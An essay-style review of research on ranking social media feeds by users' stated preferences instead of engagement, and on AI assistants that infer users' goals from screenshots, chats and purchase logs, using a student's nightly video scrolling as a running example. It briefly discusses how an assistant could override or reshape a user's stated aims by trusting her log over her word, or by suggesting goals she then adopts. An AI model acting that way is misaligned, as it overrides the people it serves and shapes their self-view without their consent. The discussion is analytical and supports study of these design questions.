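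## Ranking content by stated preferences instead of engagement

A platform that did ask the student what she wanted would still have to turn her answer into an order of posts. Feeds usually score every available post and show the highest-scoring ones first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes the core of the score as a weighted sum of predictions, such as how likely the user is to click on the post and how likely she is to like it. Engineers often add hundreds of adjustments.

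A survey answer can go into the same sum. Suppose a platform combines its engagement predictions into one number and adds a second number for stated value, which is the chance that the user would say the post was worth her time. If stated value has weight *w*, then

score = (1 − *w*) × engagement + *w* × stated value.

Suppose a provocative clip has an engagement of 0.30 and a stated value of 0.20, while a tutorial has 0.10 and 0.70.

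| Weight on stated value | Clip's score | Tutorial's score | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | Clip |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.22 | Clip |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.34 | Tutorial |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 | Tutorial |

The scores are equal when 0.20 × (1 − *w*) = 0.50 × *w*, so the tutorial ranks first once stated value has more than about 29% of the weight.

That percentage depends on how the platform measures engagement. If it counted only comments, which are rarer than clicks, the clip might score 0.03 for engagement and the tutorial 0.01, and a weight of 4% would be enough to put the tutorial first. So when a company says surveys make up a tenth of its ranking, users learn very little about how much surveys affect what they see.

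The formula also doesn't determine what the weight should be. Someone who thinks choices show what people value would set it at zero. Someone who thinks words and choices are both imperfect evidence would want to know how well each predicts an informed preference, which nobody can observe. Platforms often look for the weights that keep people coming back, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed method for finding even those.

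### Guessing what people would say

Platforms collect stated preferences by putting a question under a small random sample of posts. Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked what they thought of a video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys. A platform rarely has a person's answer about a post before showing it to them, so it trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest.

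These predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. A model with so little information will produce predictions close to the average. Suppose it predicts a stated value of 0.40 for the clip and 0.50 for the tutorial, when the actual values are 0.20 and 0.70. The tutorial then ranks first only if surveys get more than 67% of the weight, so a platform could give them half the weight and still show the student the clip.

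More survey answers would help, but perhaps not enough. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent from one person to the next. If she is right, predictions of engagement will tend to be more accurate than predictions of survey answers, even on a platform that wants to use both.

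Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Workshop participants had often found that people answered very differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. They also had trouble getting ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, since most posts are worth a few seconds of somebody's time. YouTube has used a scale with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones that end at "absolutely outstanding".

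This gives the platform a lot of discretion. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Asking this may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but it doesn't show what people want to see, since the student could think a cat video does nothing for the world and still want to watch it.

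### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well an engagement-based feed matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

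Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24).

The overall result doesn't support the complaint that engagement ranking gives people things they don't want, but users rated the ranked feed only slightly better than an unranked one. The algorithm had a much larger effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. An analyst who treated use as a measure of what people want would therefore judge the algorithm far more valuable than the users' own ratings suggest.

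Milli and colleagues then explored what would happen if users' answers determined the order. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

The feed ranked by stated preferences was also less partisan and less hostile, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People seemed to object to political abuse mainly when it targeted their own side.

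Whether that counts against ranking by stated preference depends on what the feed is for. A user may have thought about it and decided that she doesn't want to read her opponents. A feed without them then matches her wishes. Anyone who objects to that feed has to argue that something besides her preferences matters, such as whether citizens understand one another.

The small pool of tweets may also partly explain the result. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so people may have had few polite tweets from the other side to say yes to. And with three possible answers and twenty tweets, many tweets must have tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side. So the way a designer breaks ties can change a feed a great deal, even one meant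 to follow the user's wishes.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

On Facebook, by contrast, users' stated preferences favored their own group less than the feed did. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate the posts from people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above posts by friends of other races that the user wanted to see just as much. The posts users least wanted to see from their own group ranked nearly as high as posts from other groups that they wanted to see noticeably more. The pattern was the same between Hindus and Muslims in India.

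They found no detectable bias of this kind in People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. They attribute this to people scrolling through posts quickly but choosing friends with some care, since hurried choices contain more prejudice for an algorithm to learn. In a laboratory test of this explanation, 981 people picked films that strangers had supposedly recommended. People favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and by 1.4 when they had plenty of time. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism at either speed, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

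If a feed had ranked posts by those ratings, people would presumably have seen more from friends of other races. On Twitter, the same policy showed people less from political opponents. Both findings can be right, because many people who scroll past a friend of another race wouldn't defend doing so, but plenty would willingly defend ignoring the other party.

Or perhaps participants gave answers that made them look good. It is more embarrassing to tell an interviewer that you can skip your Black friends' posts than that you can skip your political opponents' posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked at the end had guessed. They add that the same bias should also have affected the results for friend suggestions. This second reply is weaker because, for friend suggestions, the researchers asked how familiar each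 person was, not how much the participant wanted to see more of that person, and few people would feel a need to exaggerate whom they recognise.

Both studies describe feeds as they were in early 2023 or before, and platforms change their algorithms often. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people's stated wishes can differ from their engagement than of what anyone will see on X or Facebook today.

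### Whether people are glad to get what they asked for

In these two studies people rated posts, but nobody used a feed built from the ratings. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did give people recommendations. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants either the article the models predicted they would most "actually" want to read, the one they would most "ideally" want to read, or a random one.

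The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. A typical pair was a story about a paternity scandal and an article of personal finance tips. Participants first said whether they would choose to read their article, and then everyone had to read it.

| | Article fitted to actual preference | Article fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
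| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

So people who got the worthier article enjoyed it less but were more satisfied that they had read it. Fanciullo would expect this, since he separates what attracts a person from what she thinks worthwhile. The title's claim is a little too strong, though, because the participants only said they felt better off. Someone who has just read about pensions when she would rather have read about a scandal might well say that whether or not she is better off.

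The experiment is also less of a test of words against behaviour than it appears, because both kinds of preference came from what people said. Someone embarrassed by her taste for scandals can give a false answer to "How much do you actually want to read this?" The models were also much better at finding articles that people ideally wanted than ones they actually wanted. In a check on the training group, the "ideal" pick scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the "actual" pick on ideal preference, but only about 4 points lower on actual preference. A commercial feed with years of someone's clicks would be a stronger alternative to the "ideal" pick than the experiment's "actual" pick was.

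A result based on one article may not apply to a feed. In normal use, 60% of the people who received the ideal recommendation would have left it unread.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 young adults who had clicked on posts from less reliable news sources than they said they wanted. Each curated a news feed for an invented person. Participants mostly valued accuracy and diversity, which they balanced against entertainment and relevance. They considered the feeds they made more satisfying and of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement.

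The researchers used an invented person so that participants would feel less pressure to look good. But people may choose worthier material for somebody else than they would want to read themselves. The researchers also left out people whose clicks matched their stated wishes, because they wanted to learn how people explain a mismatch. The interviews therefore can't show how common the mismatch is.

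### Six months with a different feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent and much longer experiment, which used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The 9,386 participants kept their ordinary feeds or received one of five alternatives. Some alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or reasoning, or if both Republicans and Democrats would probably find them valuable. Others added news from reliable outlets or posts that went against political stereotypes.

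The researchers chose these criteria, so the experiment tests whether people like a feed that somebody else considers better for them, rather than one ranked by their own stated preferences. On average, people rated their experience on the platforms slightly lower, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Their feelings about the two parties also moved closer together, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

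These effects are tiny, and the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones. But they are a reason not to assume that a person's reflective preferences must be for high-quality content. Together with the Twitter audit, they also suggest that giving users what they ask for can conflict with reducing hostility. Users in the audit would have heard less from their opponents if they had got what they asked for, and the feeds that made people slightly less hostile to their opponents were also slightly less welcome.

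### Settings that nobody changes

A platform could let the student say what kind of feed she wants instead of asking her about one post at a time. Most platforms already have buttons for seeing less of something, muting a word or switching to a chronological feed. But Cunningham and colleagues report that, on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts.

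Leaving a control unused is weak evidence that a person doesn't want what it does. According to an internal document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, when people had to turn on a setting that hid the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When the setting was on from the start, 35% left it on. As with the retirement plans that Beshears and colleagues described, people often keep whatever they are given.

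The few people who do use the controls provide useful evidence. Facebook built a model from actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used it to predict what other people would dislike. This raised the share of people who found posts worth their time by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 8% to 10%. But people also report posts to harm a rival or promote a cause, so some platforms limit the influence of these signals.

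### Describing a feed in words

At the workshop, some participants hoped that generative AI would let people describe the feed they wanted in plain language. Others questioned whether people who wouldn't press a button would write a description. Researchers have since built systems that let people give more detailed input than a click.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on interviews to feeds that people set up by hand. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the baseline and 29% preferred the baseline. Feeds set up by hand did hardly any better than the baseline, with 33% of people preferring them and 28% preferring the baseline. So people may know roughly what they want but be unable to express it through a page of settings.

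*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) asked people about their values instead of their tastes and used the answers to set the weights in the ranking score. It then reordered roughly 270 tweets from each person's engagement feed and kept the top twenty. Starting from that feed makes the tweets more likely to interest the person, and the pool was more than ten times as large as the one in the Twitter audit. But a value such as tolerance or achievement is much more general than a particular tweet, so somebody has to decide which tweets express it.

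In all these methods, people state their preferences once, when they aren't scrolling. At noon, the student would probably describe an excellent feed. By the following week she would have forgotten it, and her late-night viewing would have changed the recommendations back.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to solve this problem by asking people what they want while they scroll. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. A user writes down something she wants to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". When it's unclear whether a video fits, Compass asks her about it and revises its description of what she wants. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests avoiding video games. This is much like the tutor showing the student her log and asking what she makes of it.

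Compass changes the user's YouTube feed partly by inserting and removing videos. It also simulates a viewer who behaves as the user says she would like to. This gives YouTube's algorithm fake revealed preferences that match her stated ones, so that it will recommend more of what she asked for.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used Compass and others used a version without its prompts, so they had to update their preferences and start the simulation on their own. Compass users revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times, while almost nobody in the other group revised theirs at all. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without the prompts.

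People without the prompts spent 21.0% of their viewing time on videos they wanted to see, almost exactly the share of such videos in their feed. Compass users spent 58.7%. The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample, and what people watched seems to have depended a great deal on what the feed showed them. If so, the tutor may learn more about the student's feed than about the student from her two hours of videos.

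The trial was too short to show whether people would keep answering the prompts after the novelty wore off. A prompt can also influence the answer, as in the choice blindness experiments. A user might accept "avoid video games" because it sounds like something she ought to want. Suggestions are probably safest when she can easily reject them and will see them again a week later.

### What it would cost

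Ranking by stated preferences can reduce revenue for platforms that sell advertising. In the scoring example, if a feed had room for only one post, moving the weight from 20% to 40% would show a tutorial with an engagement of 0.10 instead of a clip with 0.30. If income were proportional to engagement, the student would have to visit three times as often to make up the difference. Real feeds have room for both posts and would lose much less. But when Facebook and Instagram gave people largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months, so a company that cares about revenue can't ignore engagement altogether.

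The loss of engagement may be smaller in the long run than at first. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of the quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks, so they could easily reject a change that would have increased engagement in the long run.

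Those quality measures were the companies' own, not users' stated preferences. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with users staying longer on the platform, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a link. The alternative feeds in the six-month experiment had small effects on active time, cutting it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and raising it by 0.32 on X.

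Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they would pay an extra 35 cents a month, but this is not very reassuring because people often overstate what they would pay. Subscriptions would give a company some reason to care whether people are glad they visited, though people also pay for months for things they have stopped using, as the gym members did.

Even a platform with no interest in revenue would have reasons to give behaviour some weight. Morewedge and colleagues argue against replacing it entirely, because people often can't explain their own preferences, and clicks can reveal tastes they would never have thought to mention. They suggest comparing stated preferences with behaviour to find where the two differ. They also give an example of how hard a difference can be to interpret. A person may value news about the economy and the climate, but feel that sport is all she can manage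 after work. A platform that followed her survey answers would show her more about the climate, while one that followed her clicks would show her football. Football may also be what she would choose on reflection at seven in the evening, but the platform would have to ask her then to find out.

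## Assistants that infer aims from a user's behaviour history

An assistant could ask the student about her aims, but some assistants also keep a history of users' behaviour, and their developers would like them to infer users' aims without asking every time. If the student wanted such an assistant to plan her week, it might already have months of her searches, messages and screen activity, and its reply would depend on what it had inferred from them.

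### From screenshots to life goals

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a program that turns screenshots of a person's computer into statements about their long-term goals. A language model transcribes the screenshots and lists small operations, such as a search or a message. It groups these into actions, then groups actions that seem to share a motive into activities. It sums up several activities as a "striving", a term from personality psychology for an aim that someone keeps returning to.

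Each inference goes further beyond what was on the screen. When Sapkota tried the program, the record included classical music videos, food orders and election news. Tempo inferred that Sapkota was managing homesickness, and from that activity it inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties. Someone else could have ordered the same food for a different reason, such as the late hour.

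Fourteen people, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, let Tempo record their computers for a week. Beforehand they answered twelve questions about their roles, routines and worries, and about what mattered most to them in areas such as work and health. Afterwards they rated from −3 to 3 the goals that three versions of the program had inferred, without knowing which version had produced each goal.

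| | Full Tempo | Tempo without self-descriptions | Goals inferred directly from screenshots, without self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of goals rated accurate | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Average fit with what matters to the person | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Adding people's self-descriptions to Tempo barely changed how accurately it described what they did or tried to do. But the share of goals they said captured something important to them rose from 73% to 87%. Screenshots seem to be a fair guide to what people do, and self-descriptions help show which of those things they care about.

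The evidence for this is weaker than those percentages suggest. The questionnaire asked people what mattered to them, so the model could partly repeat their answers. And the simplest version, which had no self-descriptions either, scored nearly as well as full Tempo on fit. The self-descriptions may therefore have made up for something that the layers of grouping had lost. (The layers did help people to feel that the goals, taken as a set, reflected what mattered to them.)

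Self-descriptions also caused mistakes when the model relied on them too heavily. "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer," one participant objected. Another thought that Tempo had read too much into everyday actions because of the questionnaire answers. If the student wrote that she was worried about failing, the model might describe an evening of comedy clips as a way of coping with exam stress.

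The recording changed what some people did, too. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. Others stopped noticing the program as the week went on. If a student knows that her assistant is watching, her log may, at least at first, give as flattering a picture of her as her answer to her tutor did.

### Guessing at motives

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring why people act as they do, since a description of someone can be accurate without explaining anything. A language model looks for observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive that would account for them. It then looks for patterns among the proposed motives. One observation can support several explanations, depending on what else the model observes. If somebody does a lot of administrative work and keeps volunteering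 for more, the model may infer that she overcommits herself. It may instead infer that she is procrastinating if she is leaving many important tasks unfinished.

Nine people rated these explanations alongside plainer statements from an earlier system. The explanations scored much higher for revealing something important about who the raters were (1.17 against −0.37, again on a scale from −3 to 3), and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but a guess about someone's motives is likely to be wrong more often than a statement about which website they use.

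Some of the program's guesses about people's aims included value judgements. One participant was told that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was a problem. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was a problem, though he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. Another participant found that several explanations fitted her only as she was during spring break, because that was when the program had collected its data on her.

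Zhao and colleagues also built Dawn, an assistant that uses these explanations to decide what help to offer. One person writing a report tended to switch to social media when the work felt uncertain. Dawn suggested splitting the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while an assistant given only information about the task suggested an outline. Twelve people rated Dawn's suggestions 4.60 out of 7 for meeting their underlying needs and the other assistant's 3.84, but found both equally useful in the moment. So inferring motives can improve the help people get, but the ratings don't show that Dawn inferred them correctly, because small tasks and breaks might also suit someone with different motives.

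### Gaps in the record

A behaviour history leaves out most of a person's life, so developers have to decide what an assistant should infer from what is missing. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 20 employees of one organisation communicated. Its system, ASPECT, searches 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats for examples of 23 traits, then fills in a 92-item questionnaire on the employee's behalf. If it finds no examples of a trait, it assumes that the employee lacks it, so somebody who never snaps at colleagues in the transcripts gets the lowest score for snapping at people.

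*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that rates people's chats for ten values, such as achievement and security, and records "no data" for a value if a conversation contains no evidence for or against it. Without that option, models in early tests gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.

Before drawing a conclusion from a gap in a user's history, an assistant needs to know whether the record would have included the behaviour if it had happened. Ninety days without an outburst at work is decent evidence of an even temper, because work gives people plenty of occasions to lose their temper. But if a student reads her textbooks on paper in the library, the absence of coursework from her phone is no evidence that she neglects it.

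Koo and colleagues also build a separate profile for each of a person's relationships, and treat none of them as more authentic. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat histories. Using only the profiles, a classifier matched further conversations to the right relationship with twice the odds of guessing. The differences between profiles also tended to agree with those the participants had described beforehand. The student might come across as ambitious with her tutor and easy-going with her friends. A developer who wanted one profile would have to average the two or choose between them, and the experiments on the "true self" suggest that people tend to choose whichever side they approve of.

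### Treating habits as preferences

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, treat the most frequent pattern in a person's past choices as her preference. In their example, a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. When she asks for a flight without naming a class, the assistant should infer that she wants economy. They built a benchmark of 4,695 such tests, in which the choices that fit the "correct" preference always outnumber those that conflict with it.

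In the hardest tests, the assistant has to fill in a detail that has never come up, as with the flight. Given the full history and a bare request, GPT-5 scored 21 out of 100 on these tests. It scored 40 with a method Yoon and colleagues propose, in which a model writes down a guess about the preference and checks it against the record after each session.

The correct answer in these tests is the one that continues the pattern in the user's history. Many of the users don't exist, because the researchers assembled their histories from unrelated dialogues, so nobody can say whether they would endorse that answer. A real user might book cheap flights because she is short of money, but happily fly business class if her employer paid.

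Yoon and colleagues apply their rule only to how a person does something, such as her price range, and not to what she does, such as where she flies, because that changes with each request. The student's conflict is over what to do with her evening, so even under their rule, a month of videos wouldn't entitle an assistant to schedule more of them.

Some past preferences shouldn't affect a new request. Somebody may want blunt criticism of her code but gentle criticism of her poems. CUPID, a 2025 benchmark by Tae Soo Kim and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell which past preferences apply. Ten models, including the leading ones of the time, had precision below 50%, so much of what they inferred was wrong or irrelevant to the request.

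Sapkota and colleagues give Tempo rather different instructions. It should look for the pursuit behind a recurring activity, not just restate the activity as a goal. A user's own notes about her goals outweigh anything the model infers from her behaviour, and if she rewrites a goal, the program stops the model from changing it back.

But Tempo also has to base every goal on something it has seen the user do, and to rephrase wishes as things the user is actively doing. A student who had hardly studied might not find her degree among her goals unless she added it herself. "Finish my degree" could also be left out because Tempo treats anything a person can complete as a project, not a striving. These rules are reasonable precautions against listing every passing wish, but they would hide the aim the student most wants her assistant to know about.

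An assistant can also use a person's habits to decide when to interrupt. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and offers help unasked. It treats an accepted offer as a success and a dismissed one as a mistake, and adjusts its behaviour to match. Ten people used it for a week. Its score, which counts welcome offers in its favour and unwelcome or missing ones against it, rose from 0.20 to 0.52 out of 1.

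If the student dismissed every suggestion that she study at ten, an assistant trained this way would learn to stop suggesting it, though at noon she might have wanted the assistant to persist. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns, and they recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned.

### Testing a profile against later purchases

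A shop can test a profile by checking it against what the customer does next. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BehaviorMem*, using more than three years of records from 1,194 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Their system summarises each user's past behaviour and adds claims about her interests, family or current circumstances, for example. A second model reads the result and tries to pick out, from a list, the product categories in which she later bought an item, saved it, put it in her cart or looked at it closely. A quarter of the categories on each list are correct, so random guessing would find 25% of the correct ones.

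In one typical set-up, forecasts made with BehaviorMem included 61% of the correct categories when the user already had a history with that kind of product, and 44% when she had little or none. A simple ranking of categories by how much and how recently she had engaged with them did slightly better in the first case (64%) and slightly worse in the second (42%). Claims about what the user was like added very little to the forecasts, since removing them all lowered the 44% by only about one percentage point.

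Wang and colleagues want their system to infer users' underlying needs, but it gets full marks for predicting a purchase that the user regrets, as the smart pantry would. Under a test like this, a profile of the student would score well if it was used to predict two more hours of videos, and badly if it was used to predict the essay she means to write.

Asking people whether a profile is right, as Sapkota and colleagues did, has a different weakness. Several of their participants accepted goals without checking the evidence because they found the goals validating. Neither study used the more demanding test of showing people the evidence and asking them again a few weeks later.

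### Thirty nights of scrolling

Suppose the student's assistant starts with information about her enrolment, fees and exams. From this, it estimates an 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1) that she values her degree more than the videos.

The assistant then learns that she has scrolled through videos every night for a month. Students who value the videos more are presumably likelier to have this habit, but plenty of students who value their degrees more will have it as well, because they are tired or tempted. Suppose 60% of the first group have the habit and 40% of the second. Nightly scrolling is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times likelier if she values the videos more, and the assistant should divide the odds by 1.5:

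4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.7.

The odds are now about 2.7 to 1 that she values the degree more, and the probability has fallen from 80% to about 73%.

Thirty nights may seem to deserve more weight than that. If the assistant divided by 1.5 once for each night, it would get

4 ÷ 1.5³⁰ ≈ 0.00002,

which is odds of about 48,000 to 1 against her. This would be correct only if each night were a separate test of what she values. But she has one habit, and it produces all thirty nights. Once the assistant knows about the habit, another night of it adds nothing. Wittgenstein imagined somebody buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, and the assistant would be making the same mistake.

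The assistant would learn more about the student's aims from an unusual evening than from another ordinary one. For example, she might leave her phone in the kitchen and still go to fetch it, even though she had slept well and had an essay due the next morning. The assistant would also learn something if the app stopped working for a week and she spent the time on coursework.

These figures are invented, and the assistant couldn't get real ones from her log alone, because the same behaviour fits many different aims. Its developers would have to assume the figures or study other students. The result also depends heavily on which figures they use. If nightly scrolling were four times as likely among students who prefer the videos as among those who don't, the odds would be even.

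What she tells the assistant is also evidence. Suppose that students who value their degrees more are 1.5 times as likely as other students to say so when they have nobody to impress. If she says it, the odds go back up to 4 to 1, which cancels out the effect of the whole month of scrolling. The assistant must count her statement only once, even if she repeats it.

### What the assistant could tell her

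Suppose the student writes that she wants to finish her degree and asks for a plan for the week. If the assistant told her that her history proves she doesn't want to finish, then at odds of 2.7 to 1 it would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and it would attribute to her an aim she disowns. She would find it hard to argue back, because an assistant that trusts the log over her word can treat anything she says as self-deception.

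The assistant could also ignore the log and give her a timetable with coursework at ten every evening. That follows what she said she wants, but she has spent the last thirty evenings doing something else and may not realise how regular the pattern is. The gym members who overestimated their visits would probably have wanted to see their attendance records before renewing their contracts.

There are other possibilities between these two.

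| Possible reply | What has to be true for it to be right | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your history shows that you care more about videos than about your degree." | She values the videos more | Deny it |
| "You watch videos because you are afraid of failing." | The assistant has guessed her motive correctly | Deny it, or accept it because it sounds perceptive |
| A timetable with coursework at ten and no mention of the videos | She will start doing what she hasn't done all month | Try again |
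| A timetable that moves coursework to noon without explanation | Her evenings are the obstacle | Follow it without knowing why |
| "You watched about two hours of videos on most nights this month. Should I plan around that, or do you want to change it?" | The log is correct | Correct it, explain it, or choose either option |

The last reply seems best. It is accurate whether she values the videos or the degree more, so the assistant can give it without judging which is more likely. It also lets her decide what the pattern means. She might answer that two hours is fine and that she would rather study at noon. The assistant could then plan for noon and stop bringing up the videos.

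Even this reply can go wrong, because "Do you want to change it?" hints that she should, and she may say yes for the same reason she gave her tutor a respectable answer. The reply is also relevant only because she asked for a plan. If she had asked for a film to watch, an unprompted report on her evenings would be intrusive, and she might reasonably wonder what else the assistant was tracking.

The assistant can be firmer about facts than about what the student values. If she says she hardly ever watches videos, the assistant should tell her that her log shows otherwise. The log can't show in the same way that she is wrong to say her degree matters more to her. The assistant could also be blunter if she had asked it to hold her to her plans.

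### Correcting a profile, and coming to believe it

If an assistant stores a claim about what the student wants, she needs to be able to change it. Sapkota and colleagues had participants correct their inferred goals using two displays. One showed each goal with the screenshots behind it, and the other showed the activities and actions that led from the screenshots to the goal. With the second display, 93% felt they could understand why the system had produced each goal, compared with 43% with the first. The two displays contained different goals, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is large.

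Participants often knew that a goal was wrong but not what should replace it. One asked for a few alternatives to choose from. That would help, but it would also let the system suggest goals to people who are unsure what they want.

European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This is simple for a wrong address, but it is harder to see how the student would prove that "values entertainment over education" was inaccurate, especially to a company whose best evidence was her log. Tempo's rule is more useful to her because a user can reject a goal without proving anything, and the model then has instructions not to propose it again.

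People also revise their opinions of themselves to match a profile. Participants in the study by Shang and colleagues went through their ratings trait by trait, with excerpts from their own conversations beside them. The researchers classified 411 of these reviews:

- In 141, the participant agreed with ASPECT from the start.
- In 142, the participant rejected its rating.
- In 42, the participant settled on something in between.
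- In 31, the participant adopted its rating.
- In 55, there was no clear verdict.

In about a third of the clear disagreements, people moved at least part of the way towards the system's view. Some seem to have learned something. One employee, for example, had claimed not to make colleagues laugh often, and then saw examples of having done so.

Other changes are harder to interpret. Two employees decided they had underrated how clearly they structured what they said. But ASPECT consistently scored people higher on this than they scored themselves, and it tended to overrate desirable traits. The two employees may have been more organised than they thought, or they may have accepted the higher score because it was flattering.

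Experiments suggest that a profile can change how people see themselves even if they are never shown it. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek found that people who believed an advertiser had chosen an advertisement for them based on their browsing came to see themselves as more like the kind of person it implied, and this affected what they wanted to buy. The effect occurred only when the implied description was plausibly connected to their past behaviour.

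If an assistant tells a student who watches videos every night that she prefers them to studying, the claim sounds very plausible. If she believed it and stopped trying to study, her log for the next month would seem to confirm it. An assistant that tested its claims only against her later behaviour would count the claim as correct, even though the claim had influenced that behaviour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

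Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a description of how their assistants should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse this reliance on reflection. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. Claude should look for the goals behind a request without assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, and it should ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous.

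OpenAI reached a similar position in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. The Spec forbids the assistant from adopting goals of its own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI. If a user's course of action seems to conflict with her long-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and respectfully, and then accept her decision.

Both companies' principles favour something like the last reply in the table. But they are statements of intent and don't show how the models behave with a real user's history. They also don't give a procedure for finding out what a person would endorse on reflection, or for weighing a month of scrolling against what she says.

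Accepting the student's decision is also complicated because her decisions can conflict. At noon she may ask for a reminder to study at ten, and at ten she may tell the assistant to stop reminding her. She could choose in advance which instruction it should follow. She should still be able to cancel this arrangement, but the cancellation could take effect the next day, as the limits did in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues.
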